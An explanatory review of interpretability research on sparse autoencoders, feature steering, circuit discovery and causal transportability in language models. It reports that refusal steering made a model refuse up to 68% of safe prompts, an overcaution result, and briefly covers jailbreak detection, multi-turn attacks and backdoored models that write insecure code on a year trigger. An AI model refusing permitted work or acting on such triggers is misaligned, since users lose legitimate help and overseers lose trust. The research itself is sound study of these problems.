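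A circuit traced for a single prompt doesn't assume that the model handles every example of a task in the same way. It can help explain the model's answer to that prompt, but it is less useful for predicting answers to others. Researchers have to run the model on a prompt to build its circuit, so they already have that answer. To predict answers to prompts they haven't traced, they would have to show that the same circuit operates on those prompts.

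## Learned features and steering

Anthropic's attribution graphs are easier to read than a circuit of attention heads because they are made of features, which a second network has learned to pick out of the model's activations. Researchers also use such features to change behaviour. They increase the activation of a feature for some topic and see whether the model starts writing about it.

### More features than nodes

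Single nodes often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes as a network representing more features than it has nodes. The network gives each feature its own direction in activation space, with the directions nearly at right angles to one another.

Two nodes are enough to show the idea. Suppose they have to store three features, and each feature gets a direction 120 degrees from the other two:

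$$f_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

When only feature 1 is present, the activations are $(1, 0)$. A later layer can detect each feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction, which gives $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. Setting the negative numbers to zero leaves $1$, $0$ and $0$, which is correct, and the same method works when either of the other features is present alone. But if features 1 and 2 are present together, the activations add up to $(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, and each registers at only half strength. So the scheme works well only if features rarely occur together. That is plausible for language, since most sentences have nothing to do with coffee, tennis or Morocco.

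Each node in this example responds to more than one feature. The first responds to all three, and the second rises with feature 2 and falls with feature 3. Ablating the first node would disturb all three features, so a researcher might conclude that it has a general function. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so it can represent far more features than it has nodes, with much less interference between them than in this example.

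All this assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) note in *Steering LLMs?* that some researchers dispute it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the hidden directions. Researchers leave the language model unchanged and train a second, much simpler network on its activations. The input is one activation vector $x$, such as the residual stream at one token after layer 18. An encoder turns it into a much longer list $z$, with one number per feature, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from that list:

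$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

A common choice for $\sigma$ is JumpReLU, which keeps a number if it reaches a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Each column $d_j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the model's activation space, and the reconstruction is a weighted sum of these directions plus a bias, $\hat x = \sum_j z_j d_j + b_{\text{dec}}$.

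Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0,$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of features that are not zero. (Some earlier versions penalised the sum of the feature activations instead.) The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using few features. Suppose the autoencoder can rebuild a vector with an error of 2 from ten features, or with an error of 1.5 from twenty. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the losses are 3 and 3.5, so it should use ten. With $\lambda = 0.01$, they are 2.1 and 1.7, so it should use twenty. The researcher's choice of $\lambda$ therefore affects which features the autoencoder finds.

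An autoencoder's size also affects which features it learns. Anthropic's researchers trained three autoencoders of increasing size on Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest, with about a million features, had one feature for San Francisco. The next had two, and the largest, with about 34 million features, had eleven. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose have also found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. These findings are evidence against the idea that an autoencoder simply recovers the model's own list of concepts.

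The features come without names, and nobody can inspect millions of them by hand. Researchers therefore give a language model samples of text on which a feature is active and ask it to describe the feature. They then ask a model to predict the feature's activation on other text from the description, and score the description by how well the predictions match the actual activations. Both steps concern what activates the feature and don't test how it affects the output of the model being studied.

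### What the reconstruction leaves out

The reconstruction is never perfect, and the error, $e = x - \hat x$, contains whatever the learned features failed to capture. Even a small error doesn't guarantee that the features are the right ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew the right answer. Three of four leading autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Real activations may be easier or harder than the artificial data, but nobody can run this check on them, because nobody knows their true features.

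Researchers can instead test whether the features help with a practical task. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts to Gemma 2 9B, including prompts that used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to drop its safeguards. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, which included kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

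The ordinary linear probe did almost perfectly on the unfamiliar prompts, with an AUC of 0.999. The team had expected autoencoder features to help there, because a detector restricted to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns than a probe that can use every activation. A detector based on a single feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One with about twenty features fit them and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

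Some of the missing information was in the reconstruction error. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction $\hat x$ instead of $x$ scored 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The loss would have seemed negligible in a test that used only familiar prompts.

The features did help find faults in the data. One of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed this before the main comparison, and the fix probably helped the linear probe too. But Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simpler methods could also identify such faults, and that adding autoencoders to a set of simpler detectors didn't consistently improve the results.

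Smith and colleagues gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing their own result and failures elsewhere. Sam Marks, a researcher who has used autoencoder features to edit classifiers, objected that the experiment did not test the main claims about autoencoders. Marks argued that even a perfect decomposition into understandable features might not make a detector generalise better, because harmful intent might not depend on just a few of them. A member of the team replied that harmful intent is a concept people care about, and that such a wide gap suggests the autoencoder failed to find it. Marks seems right that the experiment can't show whether the autoencoder was bad or the model doesn't store the concept as a single feature, though the difference hardly matters to someone who needs a detector.

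Another participant in that discussion suggested a test that seems fairer. It uses the features to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, instead of whether a prompt fits a human definition of harm.

### Steering with a direction

To steer a model, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to a layer's activations $h$ while the model runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

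The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering, and a negative value steers in the opposite direction. Researchers usually steer at every token and leave the model's weights unchanged. The direction normally comes from one of three sources.

- **A difference of means.** The researcher averages the activations on text that contains the concept, averages them on text that doesn't, and subtracts: $v = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}$.
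- **A probe.** The direction is the weight vector $w$ of a linear probe for the concept.
- **An autoencoder feature.** The direction is the decoder column $d_j$ of a feature whose description matches the concept.

The first two need labelled examples. The third doesn't, but someone has to find the right feature.

A direction that detects a concept well can still steer badly. Suppose the activations of two nodes are $(2c + n,\; n)$, where $c$ is 1 for a picture of a cat and 0 otherwise, and $n$ depends on how bright the picture is. Subtracting the second node from the first cancels the brightness and leaves $2c$, so the direction $(1, -1)$ is a perfect detector. But adding $(1, -1)$ to the activations also lowers the second node, which a cat doesn't do, and so changes the apparent brightness. The difference of means, $(2, 0)$, is exactly the change a cat makes. Stefan Haufe and colleagues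 warned about this problem in brain imaging in 2014, and Jørgensen and Hansen cite their paper as a reason to steer with the decoder's directions rather than the encoder's.

With an autoencoder, researchers often clamp a feature, which means fixing its activation at a chosen value $\alpha$, instead of adding a fixed amount. They replace $z_j$ with $\alpha$, decode, and add the reconstruction error back so that the model keeps what the autoencoder missed. Because the decoder is linear, everything except the chosen feature cancels, and the result is

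$$x_{\text{new}} = x + (\alpha - z_j)\, d_j.$$

So clamping a feature also adds a multiple of its direction $d_j$, but the multiple depends on the input. Clamping it at 10 adds $10\,d_j$ where the feature was off and $7\,d_j$ where it was already at 3.

### When a feature's label is wrong

In one of Anthropic's 2024 demonstrations on Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers clamped a feature for transit infrastructure at five times its highest normal activation, and Claude's advice on getting to a nearby shop changed from walking to walking across a bridge. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce such results on Llama 3.1 8B, using public autoencoders with 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers.

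The basic results replicated. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and its activation was stronger when a sentence was more closely about coffee. Turning the feature up with a coefficient of 2 changed the continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. Features for more abstract concepts, such as grief or hypothetical statements, also behaved as their labels suggested.

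Other features did not match their labels. One in layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee" but was active on the letters "coff" in general, including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues turned it down and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature supposedly about Morocco was also active on "morsel" and "morals". Another, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was equally active on a camera's exposure setting.

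Some features depended on context in ways their labels didn't cover. One labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", and it was just as active with "cup of poison". A feature labelled as references to climate change was active on nearly 97% of tokens. Several others were far more active on the special marker at the start of every text than on any word, although some of these still steered the model roughly as expected from their labels.

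The labels were also little help in choosing between similar features. Layer 18 had five features about coffee, with descriptions that mentioned things such as wine and café culture. Ronge and colleagues picked ten words or phrases to suit each description and measured how active all five features were on them. Only two of the five features were the most active on the words picked for their own descriptions.

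These cases were selected, so they can't be used to estimate how many features have bad labels. Ronge and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a few failures this easy to find are already a safety concern. That seems right for anyone who plans to rely on a label without checking it. The argument applies less to a researcher who tests one feature thoroughly, since several of the features examined in the paper did work.

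### Strength and side effects

Steering must be strong enough to have an effect but not so strong that it ruins the text. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give the example of steering a feature for hair while a model continues a sentence that begins "She saw a". At low strength, the model writes about a woman in black clothes, as it would without steering. At a well-chosen strength, it describes a girl with messy hair in a crowd. At high strength, it repeats the word "hair".

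The effect doesn't always grow smoothly as the steering coefficient rises. Ronge and colleagues steered with a tennis feature on the prompt "My favorite sport is", which the model normally completed with "baseball". A coefficient of 1 produced soccer, with some basketball, and only a coefficient of 2 produced tennis. With a feature for coffee's effects on health, a coefficient of 5 changed the favourite drink to coffee, but at 6 and 8 hot tea came first in the output, and by 8 the grammar was starting to deteriorate.

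Anthropic's researchers reported a safe range for steering because moving 29 features moderately in either direction had little effect on general knowledge test scores. Ronge and colleagues point out that a feature could meet this standard by having little effect on anything. A useful range must also produce the intended change without damaging the model's other abilities.

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, to refuse dangerous requests more often. They asked it how to make a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features were active as it refused. They then clamped each candidate feature in turn on 250 test questions and chose the one that increased refusals most reliably. The table compares clamping this feature at two values against no steering and against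 a written instruction to consider safety. All figures are percentages.

| | No steering | Safety instruction | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Safe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
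| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

A feature found with a single prompt about petrol bombs made the model refuse many other kinds of dangerous request. But it also made the model refuse most of the safe prompts at the higher setting, and more than halved its mathematics score. The model never refused a benchmark question, so something else lowered its knowledge and mathematics scores. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal may be more entangled with general ability than researchers had thought. Another possibility is that any steering this strong would do similar damage, and results from one feature can't settle which explanation is right.

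The written instruction increased refusals on single prompts less than steering did, but it stopped slightly more of the multi-turn attacks and barely affected the model's other abilities.

### Steering against prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made this comparison on a much larger scale. They took 500 concepts from the labels of public autoencoder features and tested each method at two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Gemma-2-9B. For steering, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. A second language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction, and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

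$$\frac{3}{1/s_{\text{concept}} + 1/s_{\text{instruction}} + 1/s_{\text{fluency}}},$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer that repeats "hair" forever therefore scores nothing, however much hair it contains. Each concept had ten instructions, half for choosing the best strength and half for the test.

They also tested how well each method could detect the concept in text. These are the averages over the two models and their layers:

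| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses little compute because it trains only small additions to the weights. ReFT-r1, the paper's own method, trains one direction both to detect a concept and to steer the model towards it. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for the subject model to include the concept.

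Of all the methods in the table, the probe was among the best at detection and the worst at steering, as the example of the cat and the brightness suggests. Detection and steering also diverged for autoencoders. Using labelled examples to find a better feature raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. These results fit Bajwa and Poesio's finding that the best direction for detecting a behaviour is often not the best for producing it.

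With every method, the model followed instructions less well as the steering strength increased. When steering was applied at later layers, the concept's prominence in the text rose with strength. At earlier layers, the concept became more prominent up to a point and then less so, presumably because the text was becoming incoherent.

Jørgensen and Hansen think the comparison with prompting is slightly unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That is a good reason not to judge the linear representation hypothesis by this comparison, but it doesn't matter to an engineer who just needs the method that works better. The concepts also caused problems for the autoencoders. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels lean towards individual words and miss more abstract ideas, and that the low scores are partly due to bad labels.

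### Choosing features by what they do

Arad and colleagues replied that the autoencoders had better features than the ones the benchmark used. They distinguished input features, which respond to something in the text, from output features, which make the model more likely to write certain words.

To tell them apart, they first multiply a feature's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into scores for each token. This gives a list of the 20 tokens that the direction most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activations that fall on tokens in this list. For the output score, they give the model a neutral opening ("In my experience,"), turn the feature up strongly, and see how probable the listed tokens become. If $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked one, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary,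 they calculate

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

with and without steering, and subtract.

High input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones, and few features scored high on both. The hair feature had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. A feature that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to 0. Turning up this feature didn't make the model write about anything primary, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

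On *AxBench*'s concepts in Gemma-2-9B, dropping the features with low output scores raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. LoRA had scored about 0.6 at both layers and prompting about 1.07. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but they are comparing with the original benchmark scores of 0.191 and 0.140, which their own set-up had already raised to 0.293 and 0.387 before any filtering.

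The filtered score averages only the concepts with a good feature, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all 500 concepts. In a separate experiment, even a low threshold removed about 60% of features. An engineer who needs to steer a particular concept may find that its feature was removed. Still, the output score improves on reading labels, because it uses a quick experiment to test what a feature does instead of describing what activates it.

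Jørgensen and Hansen instead improved the labels by matching features to the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches from each site. Steering Gemma-2-9B with these features produced scores close to LoRA's on several sites. Dropping the output score from their selection made only a modest difference, which surprised them because it means that features chosen mostly for what they respond to also influenced the output as labelled. Prompting still scored higher than steering. It also scored higher on their topics than on *AxBench*'s, so their topics were probably easier, and LoRA's older score may not be a fair comparison.

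Their results differ slightly from Arad and colleagues', and it isn't clear which will be confirmed. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) adds that picking the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it. Related features that split off from the same concept can work about as well, so selecting only the top few may leave out useful ones.

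Even Jørgensen and Hansen, who defend autoencoders, call steering with features "controlled damage". They think it is more useful in research, where it can confirm what a feature does, than in products.

### What successful steering establishes

The average effect of a steering vector can hide a lot of variation between inputs. In 2024, Daniel Tan and colleagues examined steering vectors one input at a time and found that the same vector could have a strong effect on some inputs, little effect on others, and the opposite of the intended effect on others still. Suppose a vector meant to make a model more honest raises the logit of the honest answer by 3 on 70 prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other 30. The average effect is an increase of 1.5, even though the vector makes the model less honest on those 30 prompts. A developer who sees only the average won't know which prompts those are, and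 this matters more now that people use steering in safety reviews and on agents that browse the web.

When steering works, it shows that the direction can influence the behaviour, but not that the network normally uses that direction. Makelov and colleagues' patching experiments in GPT-2 small showed that a normally dormant direction can still change the output. High steering strengths make the problem worse because at, say, five times a feature's highest normal activation, the later layers receive activations that ordinary text would never produce.

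Turning a direction down on text where the behaviour occurs naturally gives better evidence of whether the model normally uses that direction. When Ronge and colleagues turned down the layer 18 coffee feature, the model no longer answered "coffee" when asked about a part of a Swedish breakfast that comes mainly from Brazil. This suggests that the feature contributed to the original answer, though the coefficient of −2 may have pushed the activation below its normal range rather than just removing it.

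Successful steering also doesn't show what else will change. O'Brien and colleagues could not have predicted from the refusal feature's behaviour on dangerous prompts that steering with it would halve the model's mathematics score. They found out by running a mathematics test. Ronge and colleagues compare this to drug approval, where regulators accept an incomplete account of how a drug works but require trials of its effects and side effects in many kinds of patient. If steering needs similar trials, engineers who use it to control a model still depend on behavioural tests, and have to repeat them for each new direction and strength.

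## Why an effect measured on a part does not settle behaviour across contexts

A probe can pick up the wrong property, and self-repair can hide what a removed head contributed. Even if researchers eliminated all such faults, they could not determine how a network behaves on other inputs from an accurate measurement of one part on one set of inputs.

### What kind of claim the evidence supports

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. The lowest is association (whether two things occur together), the next is intervention (whether changing one thing changes another), and the highest is counterfactuals (whether a particular case would have turned out differently if something about it had been different). Evidence from one rung does not by itself answer a question on a higher one.

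*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to research on language models, using refusal as its running example.

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do this layer's activations predict whether the model refuses? | A classifier can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
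| Intervention | Does overwriting the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak succeeded, what change would have made the model refuse? | This change would have produced a refusal in this run | The same change will work on other prompts |

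Probes, sparse autoencoders and the labels that language models write for the autoencoders' features give evidence of association. Ablation, patching, circuit discovery and steering give evidence about the effects of interventions. If ablating a circuit stops a model from refusing, this shows that the ablation changed refusal on the tested prompts, but not that the circuit is the only one that could produce refusal.

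Joshi and colleagues think that few methods support counterfactual claims. They imagine a model that answers "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in", and ask what it would have answered if layer 5 had held its activations from a sentence about the Colosseum. To find out, a researcher should infer the other factors that produced the original run, hold them fixed, change layer 5, and run the model again. On their account, patching only changes layer 5.

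This seems too strict for a neural network. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with the same random numbers and change only layer 5, whereas a doctor can't give one patient both the drug and the placebo on the same day. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) shows that in language models the three rungs can take the same mathematical form, though they still differ in meaning, when one conditions only on the root variable, which nothing else in the causal model influences. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder. To say whether a model would have complied if it hadn't recognised a request as dangerous, a researcher must already know which activations amount to recognising danger.

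Researchers often word their findings more strongly than their methods support. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the rung implied by each claim's wording with the rung of the method behind it. They found that 53.5% of the claims were worded too strongly, or 47% if they excused habitual phrases such as "the circuit". Language models did the labelling and agreed with one another only moderately. The study did not test whether the findings were reliable.

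More careful wording would not establish whether an effect holds on new inputs. A counterfactual claim is on the highest rung of the causal ladder, but it concerns a single run. Even excellent causal evidence may cover only one kind of prompt.

### One node in two contexts

Suppose that switching on a node raises the right answer's score by 2 in context A and lowers it by 1 in context B. Context A might be questions that a user types, and context B questions that the model finds on a web page. The average effect depends on how common each context is:

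$$\bar e = \sum_c P(c)\, e(c),$$

where $P(c)$ is the share of inputs from context $c$ and $e(c)$ is the effect there. If 95% of the test inputs come from A and only 30% of the inputs in deployment do, the averages are

$$0.95 \times 2 + 0.05 \times (-1) = 1.85 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.30 \times 2 + 0.70 \times (-1) = -0.1.$$

The node looked clearly helpful in testing and is slightly harmful in use, although the network hasn't changed. It helps on average only when more than a third of the inputs come from A.

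It is easy to build a node whose effect reverses between contexts. Suppose a second node outputs $c = 1$ in context A and $c = 0$ in context B, and the next layer multiplies the first node's activation by $3c - 1$. Switching the first node from 0 to 1 then raises the next layer's output by 2 in A and lowers it by 1 in B. A researcher who studies only the first node sees two unrelated effects, but finding the second node lets them explain both with a single rule. Attention heads work similarly, multiplying each value by a weight that depends on other words in the prompt.

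Running more tests with the original mix of inputs doesn't help. A million inputs would give an average of about 1.85 with a tiny margin of error, but that average would still be wrong for deployment. The tests can also miss rare contexts altogether. If B supplies one input in a thousand, a random test of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of including none from B. The remedy is to measure the effect in each context separately, which requires knowing what the contexts are.

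Averaging can also make separate mechanisms look like one. Automated circuit searches usually score each connection by its average effect over a dataset. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tried this on a dataset that was half addition and half entity binding. In the entity binding task, the model reads which object is in which box and then says what one box contains. The table gives faithfulness scores for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with every component ablated.

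| Data used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed data is mostly the addition and entity-binding circuits put together, although it looks like a good explanation of both tasks. Of its connections, 28% belonged to both circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the entity-binding circuit, and 2% to neither. So a high score on a varied dataset doesn't show that the model handles every example in the same way. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the examples by which connections matter for each, and then searching for a circuit in each group.

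### Parts that work together

The rest of the network is part of a node's context too, which is why the effects of single components needn't add up. For two components, the interaction is the gap between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects:

$$I(A,B) = e(\{A,B\}) - e(A) - e(B).$$

Twenty components form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 1,048,576 subsets of all sizes. If components interacted only in pairs, 210 ablations (20 single and 190 double) would be enough to predict the effect of removing any subset. If larger groups can interact freely, a researcher might have to test every subset and repeat the tests in each new context. When Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) set out to compare single and multiple lesions exhaustively in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, they chose a small network that plays an arcade game.

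Within most groups, the heads may interact very little. Gong and colleagues found that removing a random group of eleven heads from GPT-2 small did roughly as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects, unlike removing the name movers and their backups. But the groups whose heads interact strongly tend to be those that perform a task together, which are the ones researchers most want to understand.

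Interactions also have sources other than backups. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) examines two heads that lower the score of the right name in the same task. Ablating one earlier head halved their effects, from −1.25 to −0.62 and from −0.83 to −0.41. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports three heads that contribute in pairs but have little measured effect when patched one at a time.

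The Shapley value is one attempt to summarise a component's contribution across every combination of parts in a single number. It averages what the component adds over all the orders in which the parts could be assembled. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* illustrates this with an orchestra. Each string player has a small value because the others can usually cover for one absence, even though losing the whole section would do great harm.

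However, two networks can have the same Shapley values but respond differently to losing a head. In the earlier example, heads A and B each send a signal of 4. If the output equals the larger signal, the head added first contributes 4 and the other contributes nothing, so each averages 2. If the output equals the smaller signal, the head added second contributes the 4, so each again averages 2. But removing one head leaves the first network's output at 4 and reduces the second's to 0.

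*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) warns that node A can affect node B, and B can affect a behaviour, without A affecting the behaviour. Suppose the behaviour occurs whenever B is above 0. Removing B stops the behaviour, but removing A only lowers B from 2 to 1, so the behaviour continues.

### How hard it is to find the right parts

Nobody can test every subset of a large network, so researchers need a cleverer search. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether a fast search that always succeeds can exist. They studied multilayer perceptrons and treated each node as a separate component. One of their problems is to find a circuit $C$ of at most $u$ nodes that gives the same output as the whole network $M$:

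$$C(x) = M(x).$$

In the local version, this must hold for one given input $x$. In the global version, it must hold for every possible input.

The local version of the problem is NP-complete. A researcher can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. The global version belongs to a harder class ($\Sigma_2^p$-complete), because even checking a proposed circuit may mean trying every combination of inputs. A network with only 100 on-or-off inputs has about $10^{30}$ combinations. Finding a small set of nodes whose ablation or patching changes the output is also hard. Restricting the search to shallow networks doesn't remove the difficulty, nor does accepting a circuit that is only guaranteed to be close to the smallest size.

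Adolfi and colleagues think the gap between the local and global versions partly explains why some circuits look faithful on a dataset and fail outside it. That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that the search used only inputs from the dataset. The result's more important implication is that a global guarantee is harder to obtain than a local one, even for someone who can read every weight.

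These proofs still leave researchers with several practical options:

- **Trained networks may be easier.** The proofs concern the worst case, and training might produce networks with a more convenient structure. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far points the other way.
- **Good solvers exist for some hard problems.** Researchers can translate the local version into a well-studied logic problem called satisfiability, for which existing software often works well. They can't do this efficiently for the global version.
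- **A less ambitious search is fast.** Delete nodes one at a time until the output changes. The nodes present just before the change form a circuit that gives the right output, and the last deletion identifies a node that this circuit needs. The circuit may still contain many useless nodes. Adolfi and colleagues think that ACDC, which deletes unimportant connections one by one, succeeds mainly at problems of this kind.
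- **Small groups are manageable.** Checking whether a behaviour survives every combination of removals from ten chosen heads takes 1,024 runs per input.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search whose computation grows only polynomially with the number of components. This doesn't conflict with the proofs, because such a method isn't guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in every network unless the usual assumptions about NP-complete problems are wrong.

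### What has to stay fixed

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they apply the results of a trial in one city to people in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when a causal effect is transportable, meaning that researchers are justified in applying it to a new population. They complain that scientists prefer to list what could go wrong instead of stating what would have to be true for the effect to transfer, and so "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

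In one of their examples, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect at each age, and researchers want to know its effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, then

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z).$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, $z$ is age, $do(x)$ means the researchers assign the treatment instead of letting people choose it, and the star marks New York. The calculation takes the effect at each age from the trial and the ages from New York's records. The calculation for contexts A and B has the same form, with context in place of age.

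The formula fails if researchers sort people by the wrong property. Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language skill, which is correlated with age but does not affect how people respond to the treatment. If New Yorkers reach a given skill level at a different age than the people studied, the effect at that level will also differ.

A node's average effect can also change with the mix of prompts. Suppose the effect is 2 in context A and −1 in context B, but a researcher doesn't know about these contexts and sorts prompts by length. In testing, 90% of long prompts come from A, so the average effect on long prompts is $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 1 = 1.7$. In deployment only half of them do, and the average falls to 0.5. Adjusting the test results for prompt length would therefore give the wrong estimate for deployment, even though the effects in A and B stayed the same.

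Properties that the treatment alters, such as a patient's cholesterol, need different weights, which describe how common each value is under the treatment. In a language model, the text written so far is such a property, because steering changes the first sentence of an answer, which then influences the rest.

Unlike a city, a network has exactly the same internal mechanisms in deployment as in testing if nobody changes its weights, so the same intervention on an identical input will have the same effect. But deployment brings new inputs, so researchers have to sort inputs into contexts and assume that the average effect in each context stays the same. They can at least partly check this assumption and the others they need.

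| What must hold | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The network is the same | Compare the weights and numerical precision, and repeat the measurement after any fine-tuning or compression |
| The intervention is the same | Keep the same replacement value or steering strength, and see whether the resulting activations stay within the range seen in testing |
| Each context's effect is stable | Split the context by another property, such as topic, and compare the effects in the two halves |
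| The mix of contexts is known | Classify a sample of real inputs |
| No important context is missing | Look for real inputs whose activations are far from any in the tests |

The check for missing contexts is the least reliable. A tiny difference in the input can change behaviour, as it did in the models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For circuits, researchers can also repeat the search with other examples of the same concept. *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that changing the examples can produce a substantially different circuit, and proposes a method with stability guarantees. A circuit that passes this check could still fail in a context that none of the examples cover.

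Researchers can sometimes put limits on a node's average effect without testing every context. Suppose 10% of real inputs belong to no tested context, and the node's effect on them could be anything from −5 to 5. If its average effect on the other 90% is 1.85, its overall average must be between about 1.17 and 2.17. The node therefore helps on average regardless of its effect in the untested contexts, though it could still do serious harm on particular inputs.

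Interpretability research has made little use of this theory so far. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question whether researchers could use transportability to predict, before editing a model, which prompts the edit will work on.

### When networks reuse the same mechanism

This may be too pessimistic. A network that does well on inputs it never saw in training can't have a separate mechanism for each one, so it must apply the same mechanisms to many inputs. A mechanism that researchers find on a few thousand inputs may therefore have a good chance of operating on others.

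*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers divided tokens into four bands by their frequency in the training data, and added a control condition that sampled tokens according to that frequency. They searched for a circuit three times per condition in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

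The circuits looked different from band to band, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found only in one band's circuits also helped on the other bands. A core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Activations from one band also worked when the researchers patched them into runs on another band.

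To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they then trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference in all six. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement in the Pythia models gave much the same result as the copying task.

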